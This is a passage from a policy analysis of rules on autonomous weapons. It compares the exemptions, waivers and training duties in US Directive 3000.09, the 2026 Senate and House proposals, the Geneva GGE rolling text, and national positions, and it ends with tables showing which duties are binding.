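| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected | A drone that steers itself to a truck its pilot chose |
| Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks | The Phalanx gun |
| Supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | A missile defence on an uncrewed ship |
| Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A device that jams an approaching drone |

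The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that attack objects. A weapon that selects people as targets by itself needs senior approval, but the directive does not ban it.

Whether a weapon is exempt can depend on how the operator chooses the target, so changing one software setting could change the weapon's status. If the operator picks out a particular column of tanks, that column is what the directive calls a "specific target group", and a munition limited to it is semi-autonomous. If the operator selects every tank of a certain model, the munition is autonomous, because the operator has only described a type of target.

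Control also depends on how crews use a weapon. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in its sensor's view. If a crew launches it in the wrong place and a bus is in view when the sensor switches on, the missile may attack something nobody selected. No senior official will have reviewed the missile for that risk, because it is classified as a weapon that attacks only targets people choose.

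The exemption for supervised defence makes sense for a ship's gun, but it would probably also cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode defending a base against missiles. Mistaken Patriot launches killed three allied aircrew in 2003. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it doesn't specify how much time they need to do so.

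The duties on design, testing and training still apply to exempt weapons. The service must also document why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The exemption removes a check by officials outside the programme, who have less reason than its managers to overlook a fault.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. A waiver leaves the underlying duties in place, but senior officials no longer check that they have been met. Requests are most likely in wartime, when a weapon may also have had the least testing. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026.

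### Duties of commanders and operators

Everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A brigade commander can learn very little from this about whether one operator may supervise twenty munitions. A more useful rule forbids the heads of the combatant commands to use or modify an exempt weapon for a purpose that needs senior approval without getting it. For example, a commander could not use a supervised gun approved for ship defence to hunt trucks without senior approval.

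In a Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani interpret American policy as requiring people to keep the ability to intervene and override when necessary. The directive itself is looser, since it treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, which implies that others can be unsupervised. For weapons that use AI, it adds the principle that people should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not specify how this applies once an enemy has jammed the link.

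The directive gives training more weight than it receives elsewhere. Each service must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. It must also set up training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it.

But the US Department of Defense sets no minimum score, no required practice with planted errors and no interval for retraining, so "periodically" could mean once a year for a weapon whose software changes every month. Certifying that operators have been trained also doesn't establish that they can do the job, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained. The department requires a weapon's limits to be explained to operators and commanders but does not mention the legal advisers who have to question its test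 results.

The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons and any system that is not a weapon, so it probably does not cover Maven, which proposes targets for people to strike with other equipment. If so, the Pentagon's rules on clear interfaces and operator certification did not apply to the screen where users reportedly ignored warnings before the strike on the school in Minab.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

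In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. Most of the wording came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly.

Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines an autonomous weapon almost exactly as the Pentagon does, so the disagreement was over what to require of such weapons. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, thinks Congress was responding to fears that autonomous systems might kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026).

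According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft would turn the Pentagon's existing review process into law and make several of the directive's duties more specific:

| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A condition of some exemptions | Every covered system must allow it |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures for deactivating functions | Methods for intervention or termination |
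| Manual control | No general duty | Fail-safe mechanisms that enable it |
| Records | Technology and data that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Mistakes | Data collection and new tests after changes | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The duty to allow supervision could be strict or require almost nothing, depending on how people interpret it. If a weapon has to allow supervision throughout an attack, the military could not use one designed to keep selecting targets after the enemy cuts its communications link. If it only has to allow supervision while the link works, nearly any weapon with a radio would comply. The duty to allow manual control has a similar weakness, since an operator may get control too late to use it.

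The incident repository is probably the most useful addition. Suppose a munition locks on to a concrete mixer once in each of ten units, and the operator aborts in time. Each unit may forget its single odd event, but somebody who sees all ten reports can recognise a fault, tell commanders to keep the munition away from building sites and give instructors a new exercise. The repository works only if operators report near misses honestly, which they are less likely to do if they expect a reprimand.

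Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This limit is weak because the word "appropriate" sets no minimum. The ban on using the technology to decide to launch a nuclear weapon is much clearer, but it does not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have forbidden. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and proposed a new robotics command whose tasks would include joint training.

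The House of Representatives worked on a different gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. That would cover software such as Maven. Guidelines can be weak, but the Pentagon would at least have to state how long a reviewer should spend on a proposed target, or openly decide not to. Even so, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, judged in July that important gaps remained in the steps Congress was taking.

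The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The text combines the committee's bill with the one the House passed in July, and the committee's announcement does not mention autonomous weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' copy has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. These sections cover particular equipment, whereas the Senate committee's June proposal was a general framework. The June proposals will not bind the Pentagon unless Congress passes them and they become law. A defence secretary could then no longer remove the duties by signing a new directive.

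### "Must" and "should" in the Geneva draft

The rolling text is the nearest thing to an international list of these duties. The version that the GGE on LAWS dated 18 December 2025 is provisional throughout, on the understanding that states have agreed on nothing until they have agreed on everything. Its verbs differ a great deal in strength:

| Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "Prohibited" | Using weapons that cannot comply with the law, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires; attacking civilians |
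| "Shall" | Not making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law |
| "Must" | Holding individuals accountable, suppressing violations, and having a way to investigate incidents |
| "Should" | Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks; a way to deactivate the weapon or have it destroy or disable itself; legal review; testing; clear interfaces; training; measures against automation bias |

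The draft uses the strongest wording mostly for existing legal obligations and for what happens after something has gone wrong. It describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed", but says only that states "should" take nearly all the measures that would give people that control before or during an attack.

Another paragraph strengthens the text slightly by requiring states to take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons. A state would therefore have to consider a smaller search area, though it could still decide against one.

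Under the draft's two training provisions, states "should" train commanders and operators to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, and personnel to understand the instructions for its use. But states "must" ensure individual accountability. A state could follow every "must" in the draft and still give an operator a poor screen and a one-day course, then punish that operator for failing to notice a bus. The rules would therefore allow what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Changing "should" to "must" for training would reduce this risk without limiting what any weapon may attack.

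The draft does not require anyone to watch an autonomous weapon during an attack either. It says states should make it possible to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" give it a mechanism that destroys or disables it. So a munition that nobody can contact would be acceptable if it had a reliable timer. The draft also says states should restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that excludes people as targets, but only as a recommendation, whereas the ICRC wants a binding ban.

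The expert group continued to revise the text in 2026, and an April proposal by its chair kept the phrase "in a timely manner" for deactivation. At the CCW review conference in November, states gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal force open. Løvold reported that they did not launch treaty negotiations. If the instrument is a political declaration, even provisions that use "must" will not be legally binding. Because the CCW works by consensus, a few determined states can block a change from "should" to "must".

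### Whether to set fixed thresholds

More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the expert group's session in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute. The United States opposed it, and its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

American delegates argue that existing law requires human judgement in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They add that fixed standards could put a force at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that people remain accountable however the rules are worded.

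Mako and Al-Thani are right that one threshold would not suit every weapon. In their example, a defence against drones in a dangerous area may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. But this supports setting different thresholds for different situations rather than none, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if–then" rules would do. Mako and Al-Thani also end by recommending minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

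They also warn that a rigid standard of "meaningful human control" could force operators to stay in "constant manual mode". The December 2025 draft would not do this. It calls for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, and allows people to exercise that control by limiting the weapon before launch.

The claim that existing law suffices is harder to assess. The ICRC and Sari, among others, disagree about whether checks before launch can satisfy that law, so a state that relies on it can choose the reading that suits its weapon.

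"Good faith" would shift attention to what the commander honestly believed. A commander who relies on a munition's average error rate, not knowing that the rate is far higher in snow, has acted in good faith. "Care" might still require the commander to ask about the weather, so the American phrase has some force. But neither term requires that anyone be able to stop the munition after launch, which is the main requirement that "control" would add.

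The argument about enemies is partly right. A weapon that needs an operator's consent stops attacking when the enemy jams its link, while an enemy whose weapons don't need consent can keep attacking. The argument doesn't apply to testing, clear screens or training, which may delay a weapon's introduction but don't slow its attacks. The US Department of Defense already makes these compulsory for its own forces. The United States could therefore accept them as binding requirements in Geneva with little military disadvantage, and its rivals would then have to meet them too.

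Russia also argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. On this view, Russia could say that choosing a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was adequate control over a drone that then looked for propane tanks by itself. Other states could still call the attack unlawful under the ordinary rules, but they would have no agreed standard of control to apply to the weapon.

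States and groups that want a treaty, including the ICRC, reply that national policies offer too little protection because governments can loosen them when a war is going badly. The American policy, for example, allows a waiver for urgent military need. A treaty could also forbid the transfer of the most dangerous designs, whereas a national directive mainly governs the force that issued it.

However, a treaty would bind only the states that join, and those most likely to use the weapons may not. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions faced the same problem. They negotiated their 2008 convention outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China did not join. The convention's prohibitions are clear partly because these three states did not take part in the negotiations. An instrument that the CCW adopts by consensus would include these states, but would probably use "should" in more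 of its provisions.

### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. "Involvement" is broader than "control", and Britain does not think it always requires supervision during an attack. The policy gives the example of defending a ship against hypersonic missiles, where waiting for a person could be fatal. People would control such a system mainly by setting its limits beforehand. This approach suits a narrow defensive task at sea much better than a munition searching a road for targets.

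In 2019, Australia gave the CCW expert group a paper on its "System of Control", a series of layers that begins with law and design, continues through testing, training and mission orders, and ends with a review after the attack. The paper comes closest to dividing control by level, and it treats training as a separate layer, which the Geneva draft does not really do. But it describes how a careful force already works, so it does not establish which layers another state could leave out. The same fault can also go undetected at every layer if they all depend on the same test data.

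China's position is less strict than it sounds. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the others. It described an unacceptable weapon by five characteristics: it is lethal, it acts without human intervention throughout the process, nobody can terminate it, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can evolve by learning in ways people do not expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a munition that selects people by itself would escape the ban as long as it had a working abort button, whereas the ICRC would forbid it. China would give up little under such a ban, because few armed forces would want a weapon with all five characteristics.

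### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can try to set limits as well. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon used with Maven, sought contract terms barring the model's use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon instead insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute. The Pentagon then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

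A supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, so its objections deserve attention in design. But it cannot see each attack, and the limits it sets no longer apply if the customer switches to a more flexible supplier. An agreement that refers to existing policy is only as strong as that policy, which the Pentagon writes. Bloomberg Tax's headline presents the Senate committee's draft as a result of the dispute. Legislation is a better place for such limits because it would apply to every supplier.

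### Which duties are binding

The same words can have very different force depending on who can change them. A "should" in the Geneva draft binds nobody, and neither does a "must" while the draft has no legal status. The directive's duties do bind American forces, but several depend on what a senior official considers appropriate:

| Instrument | Design | Operation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict (binding) | Legal review, for parties to Additional Protocol I. *Vague:* how much testing is enough | Distinction, proportionality and precautions. *Vague:* whether checks before launch suffice | General instruction in the law. *Vague:* anything specific to autonomous weapons |
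| Directive 3000.09 (binds the Pentagon, which can change it) | Testing, clear screens, and limits on area and time. *Vague:* the acceptable failure rate | Use that matches the weapon's tests and approval. *Vague:* "appropriate care" | Certification of operators and periodic review of training. *Vague:* content, pass mark and interval |
| Senate committee's June 2026 draft (not law) | Manual fallback and records of target selection. *Vague:* when manual control must work | Supervision and a way to stop the weapon. *Vague:* how much time operators need | Joint training under a new command. *Vague:* what operators must be able to do |
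| Geneva draft of December 2025 (not in force) | "Should" test weapons and provide clear interfaces. *Vague:* any standard for either | "Must" have a responsible chain of command; "should" limit each operation. *Vague:* the size of the limits | "Should" train operators and commanders. *Vague:* how well, and how often |
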